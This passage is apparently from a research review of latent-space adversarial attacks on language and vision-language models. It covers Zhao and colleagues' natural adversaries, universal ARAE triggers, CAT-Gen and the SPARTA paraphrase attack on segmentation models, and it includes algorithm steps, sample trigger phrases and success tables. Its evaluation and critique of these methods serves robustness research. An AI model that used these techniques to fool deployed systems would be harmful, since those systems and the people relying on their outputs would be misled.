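- The TreeLSTM classifier also uses each sentence's grammatical structure and was right on 89.0%.

In one pair, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog". In another, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods". The correct labels are contradiction for the first pair and neutral for the second. The search found these adversaries:

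| Pair | Target | New hypothesis | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilling | Embedding | The man is walking by the dog. | contradiction → entailment |
| Grilling | LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | contradiction → entailment |
| Grilling | TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | contradiction → neutral |
| Woods | Embedding | The man is lost at the woods. | contradiction → neutral |
| Woods | LSTM | The man is crying in the woods. | neutral → contradiction |
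| Woods | TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed. | neutral → contradiction |

Three of the six are clear errors. The premise about grilling doesn't mention a dog, so it can't entail that anyone is walking one or walking past one. And a man among large trees may or may not be crying, so the LSTM classifier's "contradiction" is also wrong.

The embedding classifier labeled the original woods pair incorrectly, and changing "in" to "at" corrected the label. The search accepts this change because it requires only a different output, whether or not that output is wrong. To look only for errors, the search would have to start from sentences that the target classifies correctly, which requires labeled data.

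Neither of the TreeLSTM classifier's answers is a clear error. A man walking among trees is not lost in a bed, so "contradiction" is right. "A man is winning a race" could be about someone other than the man at the grill, so "neutral" is reasonable. The search had to continue until the meaning had changed, as it did with classifier B on the six-sentence map. Zhao and colleagues observe that the more accurate classifiers needed more substantial changes, a pattern they also measured with Δz.

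The generator never receives the premise, so it has no information about which details of the hypothesis affect the correct label. Replacing the woods with a bed and replacing a beach with a trail both swap one place for another, but the premise in the woods example mentions trees, so that swap affects the label. A generated hypothesis can therefore be fluent and still have a different correct label from the original. People in a small pilot study found most of these hypotheses fluent.

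The embedding classifier's label changed when "his" became "by the" in one pair and when "in" became "at" in the other. These are function words, which some word-replacement attacks leave alone. An engineer who saw many such cases would have reason to suspect that the classifier relies too much on function words.

### Probing a translation system

A translation system has no class labels, so a changed prediction has no obvious equivalent. Zhao and colleagues replaced the label with a probing function, a yes-or-no test of the translation. They then searched for an English sentence near the original whose translation passes the test. They used the same generator and inverter as before and sent the sentences to Google's English-to-German system, as deployed on 15 October 2017.

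Their first probe tested whether the German word "stehen" (to stand) appeared in the translation. Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google correctly translated using "stehen". The team suggests that such examples could help people learn a language, for instance by showing a German speaker which English sentences produce a particular German word.

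The second probe looked for mistakes. It passed only if the English sentence contained two particular verbs and the translation contained just one of them. Three of the results were:

| English sentence found | Google's translation | Meaning of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| People sitting in a living room eating. | Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen. | People sitting in a living room. |
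| A man walking down a street playing. | Ein Mann, der eine Straße entlang spielt. | A man playing along a street. |
| A man is laughing walking down the ground. | Ein Mann lacht auf dem Boden. | A man laughs on the floor. |

Zhao and colleagues supplied the meanings. In the first translation, Google's system attached "essen" (to eat) to the word for living room. This makes a compound noun, roughly "living-room meal", so nobody in the sentence is eating.

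This probe doesn't require checking whether the original label still fits, which was the main weakness of the entailment experiment. A translation that leaves out a verb is wrong whatever the original sentence was, so the distance from the original hardly matters as long as the new sentence is good English. For example, "A man walking down a street playing" came from "Elderly people walking down a city street". The new sentence describes someone else doing something different, but its translation is still wrong because it omits the walking.

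That condition isn't always met. "A man is laughing walking down the ground" is strange English, and a system that handles ordinary sentences well could still fail on it. The examples also can't support the team's conclusion that English words acting as gerunds "often" disappear in translation. The search kept trying sentences until it found a failure, so we can't infer from its successes how common failures are. To estimate that, someone would have to translate a random sample of sentences with two verbs and count the missing verbs.

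The three entailment classifiers that the search targeted are far behind current language models, and the translations came from Google's system on a single day nine years ago. But the search used only the systems' outputs, so the same procedure could test a current system with a different probe. For translation, the probe could check whether a number, a name or a "not" has disappeared. A person would still need to read the results, but could judge each sentence and its translation without referring to the sentence the search started from.

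## What other ways of searching or steering a text generator's latent space have been tried?

Zhao and colleagues search by moving one sentence's latent vector in random directions and decoding a complete new sentence. Later methods also attack through a generator, but they change how the search moves, how many inputs a single result works on and how much of the text the attack rewrites. Some train the generator to produce text that the target misclassifies, instead of searching around a sentence.

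### Sending gradients through the decoder

Random steps are wasteful because they are chosen without information about which direction is promising. The target's gradient would provide that information, but greedy decoding blocks it. Several later methods avoid this problem with a softmax blend like the one Kusner and Hernández-Lobato used for GANs. If "dog" scores 0.5 higher than "cat" and no other word is close, the blend is 62% "dog" at a temperature τ of 1 and over 99% "dog" at 0.1. The target receives the word vectors mixed in these proportions, so the gradient can pass from its loss back to the latent vector.

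The drawback is that the target may respond differently to a mixture than to real words. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) lowers the temperature as the search goes on and then decodes the final vector in the ordinary way. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant that samples one real word at each position but still lets an approximate gradient through. Both methods need white-box access, meaning the attacker has the target's parameters, whereas Zhao and colleagues needed only its labels.

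### One change for many inputs

Song and colleagues use the gradient to find a trigger, a short phrase that makes a classifier fail on many different texts when placed before them. Earlier triggers, found by searching over words, were easy to spot. One was "zoning tapping fiennes", whose words have an average frequency of 14 in a standard set of film reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews.

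The new triggers come from an ARAE trained on a billion words of text. The search starts from a random noise vector z₀, so it needs no inverter, and repeats four steps 1,000 times:

1. Decode the current vector z into a phrase and put it in front of a batch of texts that share a label.
2. Compute the classifier's loss L on these texts and the gradient of L with respect to z.
3. Move z in the direction that increases the loss.
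4. If z is now more than ε = 10 from z₀, move it back to the nearest point within that distance.

A smaller ε gave weaker triggers, and a larger one gave less natural phrases. If the noise vectors had 100 coordinates, as in Zhao and colleagues' model, an ε of 10 would be about the typical length of a whole vector and nearly 40 times the average distance of 0.26 in their search. The trigger search can move this far from its start because the trigger doesn't have to resemble any particular sentence.

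The whole search runs from 256 starting points. The team then picks the trigger with the lowest value of accuracy + 0.05 × GPT-2 loss, where the second term measures how improbable the phrase is to GPT-2, a pretrained language model. For comparison, they also took the most damaging of 256 random ARAE phrases, without any gradients, and ran an earlier word-level search. These are the classifiers' accuracies with eight-word triggers:

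| Texts | No trigger | Best random ARAE phrase | Gradient search in the ARAE | Word-level search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 89.0% | 43.2% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative film reviews | 82.6% | 39.7% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Entailment pairs | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral pairs | 86.5% | 8.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.8% | 42.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

Gradients help on the film reviews. The trigger for negative reviews was "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", and a shorter one, "combined energy efficiency", cut accuracy to 20.0%. Song and colleagues banned a list of sentiment words from these triggers, so a review's correct label probably stays the same in most cases. The triggers also reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier that the search had never used, by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

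The results on sentence pairs are harder to interpret, because the trigger goes in front of the hypothesis and adds a claim to it. For example, "Children smiling and waving at camera" entails "There are children present", but not once the trigger "he was jailed" is added to the hypothesis. That trigger cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%, but "entailment" is no longer the correct label for most of those pairs, so the classifier's output probably should change. This would also explain why random phrases did as well as the gradient search. Contradiction pairs are a better test, since a hypothesis that contradicts the premise usually still does so after another claim is added. The attack did worse on these than on any other type of sentence pair.

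Song and colleagues asked people whether the texts looked natural but did not ask them to label the texts. Raters called 44% of the texts with ARAE triggers natural, compared with 23% for word-level triggers and 83% for real text. Much of the triggers' fluency comes from the final selection rather than the latent space. When the team chose sentiment triggers by accuracy alone, the triggers were hardly any more damaging, but GPT-2's loss per token rose from about 6.8 to 8.8, making each token roughly eight times less probable on average.

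Some methods find readable triggers without a latent space. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) search over words, filter them by part of speech and penalize improbable phrases. On the same film-review data, their triggers reduced accuracy to as little as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones.

Even a fluent trigger can look out of place next to the text that follows it. When raters compared triggers on their own, 78% preferred the ARAE's to the word-level ones, but only 61% did when the triggers came with ordinary text. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating natural adversarial examples with universal perturbations for text classification*, avoid this problem by making the shared change in the latent space. They use the target's gradients to find a single vector, add it to the latent vector of each original sentence and decode the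 results. The same shift produces a different new sentence from each original.

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a forerunner by Gao and Oates, who added the same small vector to every word's vector in a text. The altered vectors generally don't correspond to real words, whereas a decoder always produces words.

On SNLI, the shared shift cut one classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 88.35% to 2.26%, and Gao and colleagues also report that the new sentences are natural. But a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of classifier error for entailment than for the other classes. A premise entails a hypothesis only if it supports everything in it, so a shift that changed the person or the action in every hypothesis would make most of the original labels wrong. Zhao, Kim and colleagues made this kind of change by adding a fixed vector, which turned "sleeping" into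 "walking" in ARAE sentences. People would have to label the decoded pairs to show how much of the drop is classifier error.

### Adding to the text instead of rewriting it

Another way to preserve the label is to leave the original text unchanged and add a generated sentence. Wang, Pei and colleagues generate this sentence with an autoencoder built around the dependency tree, a diagram of which words in a sentence depend on which others. The encoder combines word vectors from the leaves of the tree up to the root, and the decoder writes words from the root down. The decoder receives the tree as well as the vector, so the new sentence follows the grammatical structure of the encoded one. The attacker can change either the root's vector, which represents the whole sentence, or the vectors of individual words.

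The search looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖ + β · max(ℓ − s, −κ).

Here, s is the target's score for the wrong answer that the attacker wants, ℓ is its highest score for any other answer, and β is a weight. The second term falls until the wrong answer leads by κ. After that, only a smaller δ improves the result. The attacker here wants a particular wrong answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues accept any change of output.

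For restaurant and shop reviews, the search starts from a sentence in the review. One very negative review included "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around," which the search changed to "I kept expecting to see chickens and chickens walking around." Adding the new sentence to the front of the review raised the predicted rating from the lowest to the highest.

For question answering, the search starts from a false answer. In one example, the passage says that Jonathan Powell suspended production of a television series in 1989, and the question is "Who ended the series in 1989?" The search turned "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" into "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and adding this sentence to the passage changed the system's answer to "Donald Trump". The added sentence may not share any words with the sentence that contains the correct answer, a rule meant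 to keep it from contradicting the passage. This safeguard is weak because two sentences can contradict each other without sharing a word.

Moving the word vectors lowers BERT's accuracy more than moving the root does, but it produces worse text. BERT's accuracy on the reviews was 70.3% before the attack, 36.3% after changes to the root and 0.7% after changes to the words. When people compared the two kinds of review for quality, about two thirds of the votes went to the root version. Changing the root can still produce ungrammatical text, such as "Donald Trump networks regain a rating leads on american on 1985."

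The tree seems to matter a great deal. An older question-answering model gave exactly the right answer 60.0% of the time. Changes to the tree's root reduced this to 29.3%, while the same attack with a standard LSTM autoencoder reduced it only to 51.3%. The LSTM autoencoder also reconstructed sentences less accurately, with a loss of 1.43 compared with 0.63, although the tree decoder has an advantage there because it receives the sentence's structure.

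The added sentences lowered people's accuracy on the reviews from 95% to 82%, more than tripling their mistakes, and lowered their score on questions from 91 to about 82. Wang, Pei and colleagues still conclude that the sentences barely affect people. They attribute much of the drop on questions to random tie-breaking between raters' answers, because always choosing the tied answer closest to the truth raised one of the scores from 83 to 89. But that rule can never lower a score, and it would also raise the score on unaltered passages if any of those answers were tied.

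*AdvExpander*, by Shao, Liu and colleagues, adds less text. It inserts modifiers, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people". The generator is a conditional VAE, a VAE that receives extra information along with the latent vector, here the phrase to expand and the type of modifier. The researchers suspected that the inverter had too little training data, so they trained their generator on a billion-word corpus. The generator writes only a few words, so it has fewer chances to make grammatical mistakes.

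A parser and a set of handwritten rules first determine where a modifier can go. The search then samples latent vectors, decodes them into modifiers and inserts each one into the text. It trains a small network to produce a distribution of vectors, rather than moving a single vector. Reinforcement learning shifts this distribution towards modifiers that lower the target's confidence in the correct label, while a penalty keeps it close to the original prior. The decoder stays fixed, which protects the grammar of its output. The attack needs the target's confidence scores but no gradients, and uses at most 240 queries for a sentence pair or 400 for a film review.

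If two questions are paraphrases, the attack inserts the same modifier into both. Adding "whom I interviewed" to both questions in a pair about car accessories changed BERT's output from "paraphrase" to "not a paraphrase", although the questions were still paraphrases. This rule addresses the weakness of triggers on entailment pairs, which add words only to the hypothesis.

Shao and colleagues' attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.7% to 27.2% on SNLI, from 91.3% to 44.2% on question pairs and from 92.0% to 16.4% on film reviews. Jin and colleagues' synonym attack lowered accuracy further on all three. Shao and colleagues also tested their attack on a film-review classifier with a certified defense against word substitutions. Its accuracy dropped from 79.3% to 6.6%, because the defense's guarantee doesn't cover inserted words.

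People still agreed with the original label for most of the expanded texts:

| Texts | Unaltered | Inserted modifiers | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs | 85.0% | 80.0% | 71.5% |
| Film reviews | 88.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |

As a baseline, people disagreed with 12% to 15% of the labels on the unaltered texts. Inserting modifiers didn't make the questions more grammatical than swapping synonyms did, though. On a three-point scale, raters gave the questions with inserted modifiers 2.39, compared with 2.45 for those with synonym swaps and 2.65 for the originals.

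### Steering the generator

CAT-Gen, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, rewrites the whole text but tries to control what changes. Its decoder receives two vectors, one for the text and one for an attribute that shouldn't affect the label. In their experiments, the texts are product reviews, the label is sentiment and the attribute is the type of product. A positive review of a kitchen product should stay positive when CAT-Gen rewrites it as a phone review.

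The model first learns to copy reviews. A classifier of product types then helps train the decoder to write about a different product when the attribute vector changes. The attack keeps the review's vector fixed, generates a version for each of the other product types (only nine when there are ten types), and returns the one that most increases the target's loss.

One reviewer praised an "amazing knife" they had used for a long time and wrote that they "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". The phone version of this positive review praised an "amazing case" but continued "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle", and the target labeled it negative. The decoder changed the product as intended, but it also replaced "switched" with "problem", which introduces a complaint. Wang, Wang and colleagues define the attribute as irrelevant to the label, but the decoder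 can still change other words that are relevant.

CAT-Gen's reviews scored as more fluent than those altered by the word swaps of Alzantot and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues on two of three language models. On the third, Jin and colleagues' reviews scored slightly better. CAT-Gen's attacks also transferred better to other classifiers. After retraining, the same type of classifier correctly labelled 49.3% of CAT-Gen's successful attacks, compared with more than 80% for both kinds of word swap. The team takes this as evidence of a stronger attack. However, the same pattern would appear if CAT-Gen had changed the reviews' actual sentiment, because any good classifier would then disagree with the old label. CAT-Gen's evaluation used no human labels, so it can't separate the two explanations.

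Ren, Lin and colleagues go further in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*. They change the generator so that almost any point in its latent space decodes into an attack. Their conditional VAE receives a class, such as "negative", along with the latent vector. Its training combines three aims:

- reconstruct real reviews and keep their vectors close to the prior, like an ordinary VAE;
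- make the target assign the wrong class, using gradients passed through a softmax blend;
- fool a set of discriminators, one for each class, that learn to tell real reviews of that class from generated ones.

After training, the attacker draws a random vector, picks a class and decodes. This takes 0.014 seconds per text and doesn't require an original sentence or further access to the target.

An ordinary VAE sometimes produces text that the target misclassifies by chance. This happened for 10.3% of random texts in the style of short film reviews and 20.1% in the style of longer ones. With the full training, the rates were 90.2% and 93.9%. The team then removed the discriminators and checked 100 texts by hand in each case:

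| Training | Review length | Target misclassified | Valid on manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| With discriminators | Short | 90.2% | 75% |
| Without discriminators | Short | 94.1% | 15% |
| With discriminators | Long | 93.9% | 73% |
| Without discriminators | Long | 94.3% | 12% |

Removing the discriminators raised success rates only slightly, but most of the texts were no longer real attacks. The easiest way to make the target call a supposedly positive review negative is to use words like "bad", and people will then call it negative too.

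The discriminators also improved fluency. Ren and colleagues report perplexities of 2.79 with the discriminators and 7.32 without on the short reviews, but their formula gives the average log loss per word, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If they used natural logarithms, the actual perplexities would be about 16 and 1,500.

The methods differ in what they change and in how they try to keep the original meaning or label:

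| Method | What changes | Access to the target | How much new text | Protection for meaning or label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Latent vector of one sentence | Labels | Whole sentence | Short distance from the original vector |
| Song and colleagues | Noise vector of a shared trigger | Gradients | Phrase before the text | Original text stays; no sentiment words in sentiment triggers |
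| Gao and colleagues | One shift added to every latent vector | Gradients | Whole sentence | Search starts from each original's vector |
| Wang, Pei and colleagues | Root or word vectors in a tree autoencoder | Gradients | Extra sentence | Original text stays; no words shared with the answer sentence |
| *AdvExpander* | Distribution of a modifier's latent vector | Confidence scores | Modifiers within the text | Original words stay; same modifier in both halves of a matching pair |
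| CAT-Gen | Attribute vector | Confidence scores | Whole text | Review's vector stays fixed; attribute chosen as irrelevant to the label |
| Ren and colleagues | The generator itself | Gradients during training, none afterwards | Whole text | One discriminator for each class |

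## What changes when the search runs in a large pretrained text autoencoder?

In the attacks described so far, researchers trained their own generators, and an ARAE could lose much of a sentence just by encoding and decoding it, before the search changed the latent vector. Zinkovich and colleagues instead use SONAR, a text autoencoder that Meta had already trained on 200 languages. Their attack, SPARTA, searches SONAR's latent space for paraphrases that mislead vision-language models.

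### An autoencoder built from a translation model

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) starts from a Meta translation model with about a billion parameters. An ordinary translation decoder can use the encoder's output for every input token as it generates text. *SONAR* averages those outputs into a single vector, and the decoder receives only this vector from the encoder.

Zinkovich and colleagues say the vector has 768 numbers, but this seems to be a mistake. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) gives 1,024, as does the example output for a copy of the encoder hosted on Hugging Face. Either way, the space has far more dimensions than the 100 that Zhao and colleagues searched.

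SONAR's training minimizes

translation loss + 0.1 · embedding loss + 0.01 · denoising loss.

The denoising loss measures how well the decoder recovers a sentence from the vector of a damaged copy. The translation loss measures how well the decoder writes a sentence's translation from the sentence's vector. A French sentence and a Spanish one with the same meaning must produce the same English sentence, which is easiest if their vectors are similar. But a powerful decoder can also turn two distant vectors into the same sentence, so the embedding loss penalizes the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. On its own, that penalty could make every vector identical. The other two losses prevent this because the decoder needs different vectors to write different sentences.

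Duquenne and colleagues compared several mixtures of these losses. They measured reconstruction with the word-overlap score BLEU. They also tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of its English translation than to those of other sentences, including altered translations with, for example, a different name or number. These are the averages over 200 languages:

| Training | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Wrong translation closest |
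|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation + plain autoencoding | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation + 0.1 · denoising | 41.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation + 0.1 · embedding | 27.2 | 14.3% |
| SONAR's mixture | 32.4 | 15.2% |
| SONAR's mixture, then more decoder training | 41.7 | 15.2% |

Training with plain autoencoding let the model reproduce sentences very accurately, but sentences with the same meaning no longer had matching vectors. A latent search needs some of both, and SONAR's mix of training objectives gives up a lot of reconstruction accuracy for better matching.

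The extra decoder training in the last row recovers some of that accuracy without moving any vectors. The decoder is trained to write a sentence's translation from a random point on the line between the vectors of the sentence and the translation, so it is trained on some points that don't belong to any real sentence. SONAR has no other training of this kind, since it is neither a VAE nor a GAN.

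SONAR's copying errors are often paraphrases. In one long example sentence from Duquenne and colleagues, a professor "cautioned" that research was in its "early days". In SONAR's copy, he "warned" that it was in its "early stages", but his name, his university and the city are unchanged.

Zinkovich and colleagues used BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how well three models reconstructed text from ReasonSeg, a set of queries about images. SONAR scored 0.72. GVAE, a VAE that uses graphs of sentence structure, scored 0.22, and DeCap, a decoder for the vectors of the image-and-text model CLIP, scored 0.02. None of the three was trained on these queries.

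Those are weak competitors, and a score of 0.72 is not unusual. The best ARAE of Cífka and colleagues scored about the same on news summaries, though it had trained on the same kind of text. SONAR's advantage is that it works on unfamiliar text. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a forum post unconnected with SPARTA, also rates the SONAR models as the best available for turning a text into one vector and back.

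SPARTA also doesn't need an inverter or generator. It starts from the encoder's vector and sends each new vector straight to the decoder, so going from text to vector and back takes two networks instead of four.

### How SPARTA moves through the space

SPARTA targets reasoning segmentation models. These models take an image and a query, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", and mark the pixels that answer it, producing a mask. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the mask's quality by dividing the area shared by the predicted and correct masks by the total area they cover together. If each mask covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67.

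Zhao and colleagues sampled around a fixed point until a label changed. SPARTA samples around a point that moves, and learns from each batch where to move it:

1. Encode the query as a vector z₀. Set up a Gaussian distribution with its mean μ at z₀ and its own spread σ for each coordinate.
2. Draw 32 vectors from this distribution and decode each into a sentence.
3. Give each sentence to the target together with the image, and compute the reward, which is minus the IoU of the resulting mask.
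4. Turn the rewards into advantages, which show how much better or worse each sentence did than the rest of the batch.
5. Adjust μ and σ to make vectors with high advantages more probable, with a penalty for moving μ away from z₀.
6. Decode the new μ, save the sentence and return to step 2.

Zinkovich and colleagues list 100 rounds in their settings. The decoder uses beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial sentences at each step instead of one. As with greedy decoding, the same vector always produces the same sentence.

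SPARTA estimates the gradient of the average reward from the samples, so it needs no softmax blends, no access to the target's parameters, and no gradient through the decoder or the target. This works because the average reward changes smoothly with μ. Although a tiny change to a single vector usually leaves the decoded sentence unchanged, a tiny change to μ makes some sentences slightly more probable and others slightly less.

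Suppose a batch had only four sentences, with IoUs of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The rewards are −0.8, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.3, with an average of −0.65. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.21, gives advantages of roughly −0.7, −0.7, −0.2 and +1.7. The update moves μ towards the fourth vector and away from the others. SPARTA also subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, which cancels out here if it is the same for all four sentences. Even a batch of good masks is informative, because some are slightly worse than others.

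The estimate is noisy, though, because a batch of 32 vectors covers at most 32 directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions. SPARTA has to compensate with many small moves.

To keep any one batch from moving μ too far, SPARTA uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Let ρ be a vector's probability density under the adjusted Gaussian divided by its density under the one that produced it, and let A be its advantage. The update tries to increase the average of

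min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where clip replaces values below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearest limit. Once a good vector has become 1.2 times as probable, making it more probable brings no further gain. This matters only if SPARTA makes several updates from the same batch, because ρ is exactly 1 before the first. The published pseudocode shows one update per batch, but the settings list 100 "PPO epochs", which usually means 100 passes over the same batch.

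The penalty for moving away from the original is 50,000 · ‖μ − z₀‖². The weight is large, but SONAR's coordinates are small, all below 0.01 in absolute value in Hugging Face's printed example. If SPARTA uses vectors on the same scale, shifting all 1,024 coordinates by 0.0001 gives a penalty of about 0.5, and shifting them by 0.001 gives about 51.

The penalty applies only to μ, so individual samples can lie further away. Their distance depends on σ, which hardly changes during the search because its learning rate is 50 times smaller than μ's. Zinkovich and colleagues don't list the starting value of σ, although it largely determines how different the candidate sentences are. The penalty also doesn't measure changes in meaning, so a step that inserts "not" gets the same penalty as any other step of the same length.

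### Results on six segmentation models

Zinkovich and colleagues attacked four checkpoints (trained versions) of LISA, one of LISA++ and one of GSVA. They used 300 queries from ReasonSeg and 300 from LLM-Seg40K. The LLM-Seg40K queries average 15.2 words, while the SNLI sentences that Zhao and colleagues used had at most ten.

They compared SPARTA with three other attacks:

- GBDA uses the target's gradients to replace tokens.
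- Qwen3-32B, a large language model, writes one ordinary paraphrase without any feedback from the target.
- PAIR, originally a method for getting language models to break their rules, has Qwen3-32B rewrite the query ten times. Each time, the model receives its previous attempt and the resulting IoU.

An attack succeeds at the 10% threshold if it finds a paraphrase that an automatic judge accepts as valid and that lowers the IoU by at least 10% of its original value. A drop from 0.80 to 0.72 is enough, so the mask can still be quite good after a successful attack.

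The main measure, mSR, averages the success rate over all thresholds. If the thresholds run evenly from 0% to 100%, this equals the average relative drop in IoU, with failed attacks counted as zero. An mSR of 25 therefore means that the attack removed a quarter of the IoU on average. These are the scores for SPARTA and the best of the other attacks:

| Target | LLM-Seg40K: best other attack | LLM-Seg40K: SPARTA | ReasonSeg: best other attack | ReasonSeg: SPARTA |
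|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B | 13.5 (Qwen3) | 26.6 | 14.6 (PAIR) | 25.8 |
| LISA-explanatory 7B | 16.1 (PAIR) | 24.6 | 14.6 (PAIR) | 14.0 |
| LISA 13B | 11.0 (PAIR) | 23.2 | 13.3 (PAIR) | 16.3 |
| LISA-explanatory 13B | 11.4 (PAIR) | 25.0 | 11.3 (PAIR) | 17.5 |
| LISA++ 7B | 10.7 (Qwen3) | 16.2 | 21.1 (PAIR) | 15.4 |
| GSVA 13B | 16.0 (PAIR) | 27.9 | 15.1 (PAIR) | 22.7 |

On average, SPARTA scored 84% higher than the best other attack on LLM-Seg40K and 29% higher on ReasonSeg. PAIR beat SPARTA twice, both times on ReasonSeg. Its lead against LISA-explanatory 7B is too small to mean much with 300 queries, and SPARTA succeeded more often at the 10% threshold (26.9% to 23.2%). PAIR won clearly against LISA++ 7B, succeeding 31.8% of the time at the same threshold, compared with 23.1% for SPARTA.

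Comparisons between targets need more care. GSVA was among the easiest to attack, but Zinkovich and colleagues found that the released version performed much worse than its published results even without an attack. One of its ReasonSeg scores was 40.0 instead of 56.4. The measure uses relative drops, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.09 counts as much as one from 0.80 to 0.72. This can make a model with poor masks look especially fragile.

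### 3,200 attempts against ten

SPARTA tests far more sentences on the target than PAIR does. It runs 100 rounds of 32 samples, or 3,200 sentences per query, and measuring the IoU of each round's saved sentence could add another 100. Zinkovich and colleagues write that they gave PAIR ten refinements to match SPARTA's number of iterations, but SPARTA has 100 iterations in their own settings. Even with only ten rounds, SPARTA would have tested 320 sentences to PAIR's ten.

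Averaging the published success rates at the 10% threshold over the six targets gives:

| Attack | Effort per query | LLM-Seg40K | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 400 gradient steps | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 sentence | 21.0% | 20.7% |
| PAIR | 10 sentences | 22.4% | 24.5% |
| SPARTA | up to 3,300 sentences | 38.8% | 32.3% |

A single paraphrase from Qwen3-32B, written without any knowledge of the target, succeeded on 21% of queries, more than half of SPARTA's success rate. PAIR did only slightly better with ten attempts. If each paraphrase had an independent 21% chance of success, ten would succeed on about 90% of queries. Paraphrases of the same query are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but PAIR's result still seems to understate what a language model can achieve in ten attempts. One reason may be that PAIR's rewrites sometimes became so long and abstract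 that they resembled riddles, and the judge rejects many such rewrites.

The final selection also favors SPARTA. The evaluation keeps the most damaging valid sentence from each attack, and SPARTA can submit up to 100 sentences while PAIR can submit only ten. SPARTA therefore has more chances both to find a good paraphrase and to have the judge wrongly accept a bad one.

Two further experiments would help explain SPARTA's lead. In one, Qwen3-32B would write as many paraphrases as SPARTA tests, and the evaluation would keep the best. If this did as well as SPARTA, searching the latent space would offer no advantage over asking a language model repeatedly. In the other, SPARTA would draw all 3,200 vectors around z₀ without moving μ. If this did as well, the reinforcement learning would be unnecessary. Zinkovich and colleagues report neither experiment. They also don't report how the targets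 respond to sentences decoded from the unmoved vectors, so some of the successes could come from SONAR's imperfect copying alone. Those would still be failures of the target if the copies were valid paraphrases, but the search would not have caused them.

Computing time is an obstacle to such experiments. The whole benchmark took 1,728 GPU hours, or about 29 minutes for each combination of a query and a target. This may be acceptable for someone testing their own model, but for an outsider, sending 3,200 variations of one question about one image to a commercial service would be slow and easy to notice.

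Zinkovich and colleagues also combined all four attacks, taking the most damaging valid paraphrase for each query. At the 10% threshold, the combination succeeded on an average of 54.3% of LLM-Seg40K queries and 59.3% of ReasonSeg queries, compared with 38.8% and 32.3% for SPARTA alone. So for about 27% of ReasonSeg queries, another attack found a successful paraphrase and SPARTA did not, despite its thousands of attempts. SPARTA's search stays close to one vector and can produce only what SONAR's decoder outputs there, whereas a language model can reword the query from scratch. The latent search is therefore more useful as an addition to paraphrasing by language models than as a replacement for it.

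### A newer autoencoder

Zinkovich and colleagues published SPARTA at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, still claiming up to a twofold improvement over earlier methods. Meta has since replaced the autoencoder that SPARTA uses. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, OmniSONAR, which is built from the language model Llama and extends to more than 4,200 language varieties. No published attack seems to have used OmniSONAR yet.

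SONAR's training losses bring translations together but don't explicitly push other sentences apart. Janeiro and colleagues add a loss that does, and the sentences it pushes away include near misses written by a language model. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", the near misses include "It was not carrying a special mission unit" and a version with 12 units. If such sentences end up further from the original, a short step in a latent search is less likely to reach one of them.

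That would still have to be tested, because the new loss separates the vectors of real sentences but doesn't control what the decoder outputs at the points in between. The loss also compares the directions of vectors, while SPARTA's penalty uses the straight-line distance between them. An attack on OmniSONAR might therefore need a different penalty and a new weight for it.

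## Are the decoded sentences fluent, and do they keep the original label?

SPARTA's success rates count only the paraphrases that an automatic judge accepts, so they depend on how reliable the judge is. All the attacks described so far need some check that the new sentence is fluent and keeps the original's label. If the original is a positive review, "The film is bad" is fluent but reverses the label, while "This film good, very enjoy" keeps the label but isn't fluent.

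### Lost in a bed

The example about the man among the large trees shows how hard it can be to check a label. When "lost in the woods" became "lost in a bed", the TreeLSTM classifier's output changed from neutral to contradiction. Zhao and colleagues give the correct label only for the original pair, so readers have to work out the new pair's label.

SNLI's labels seem to assume that both sentences describe the same man at the same moment. Otherwise "The man is walking his dog" couldn't contradict a premise about a man grilling, because he could do one after the other. On that assumption, a man walking among large trees is not in a bed, and "contradiction" is correct. The example is weak evidence of a classifier error, because the pair is neutral only on a strained reading in which the man is in a flower bed.

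Zhao and colleagues assume that small steps keep a sentence in its class, but they acknowledge that some of their generated samples seem to belong to a different one. They reply that it took much larger changes to alter the classifiers' predictions in those cases. This may justify using distance to compare classifiers, but if a sample's class has changed, a classifier that gives it the new label has not made a mistake.

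Checks for grammar and word overlap would not catch the problem. "The man is lost in a bed" is grammatical and keeps five of the original's seven words, only one fewer than "The man is crying in the woods", which did expose a clear error in the LSTM classifier.

### Measuring fluency

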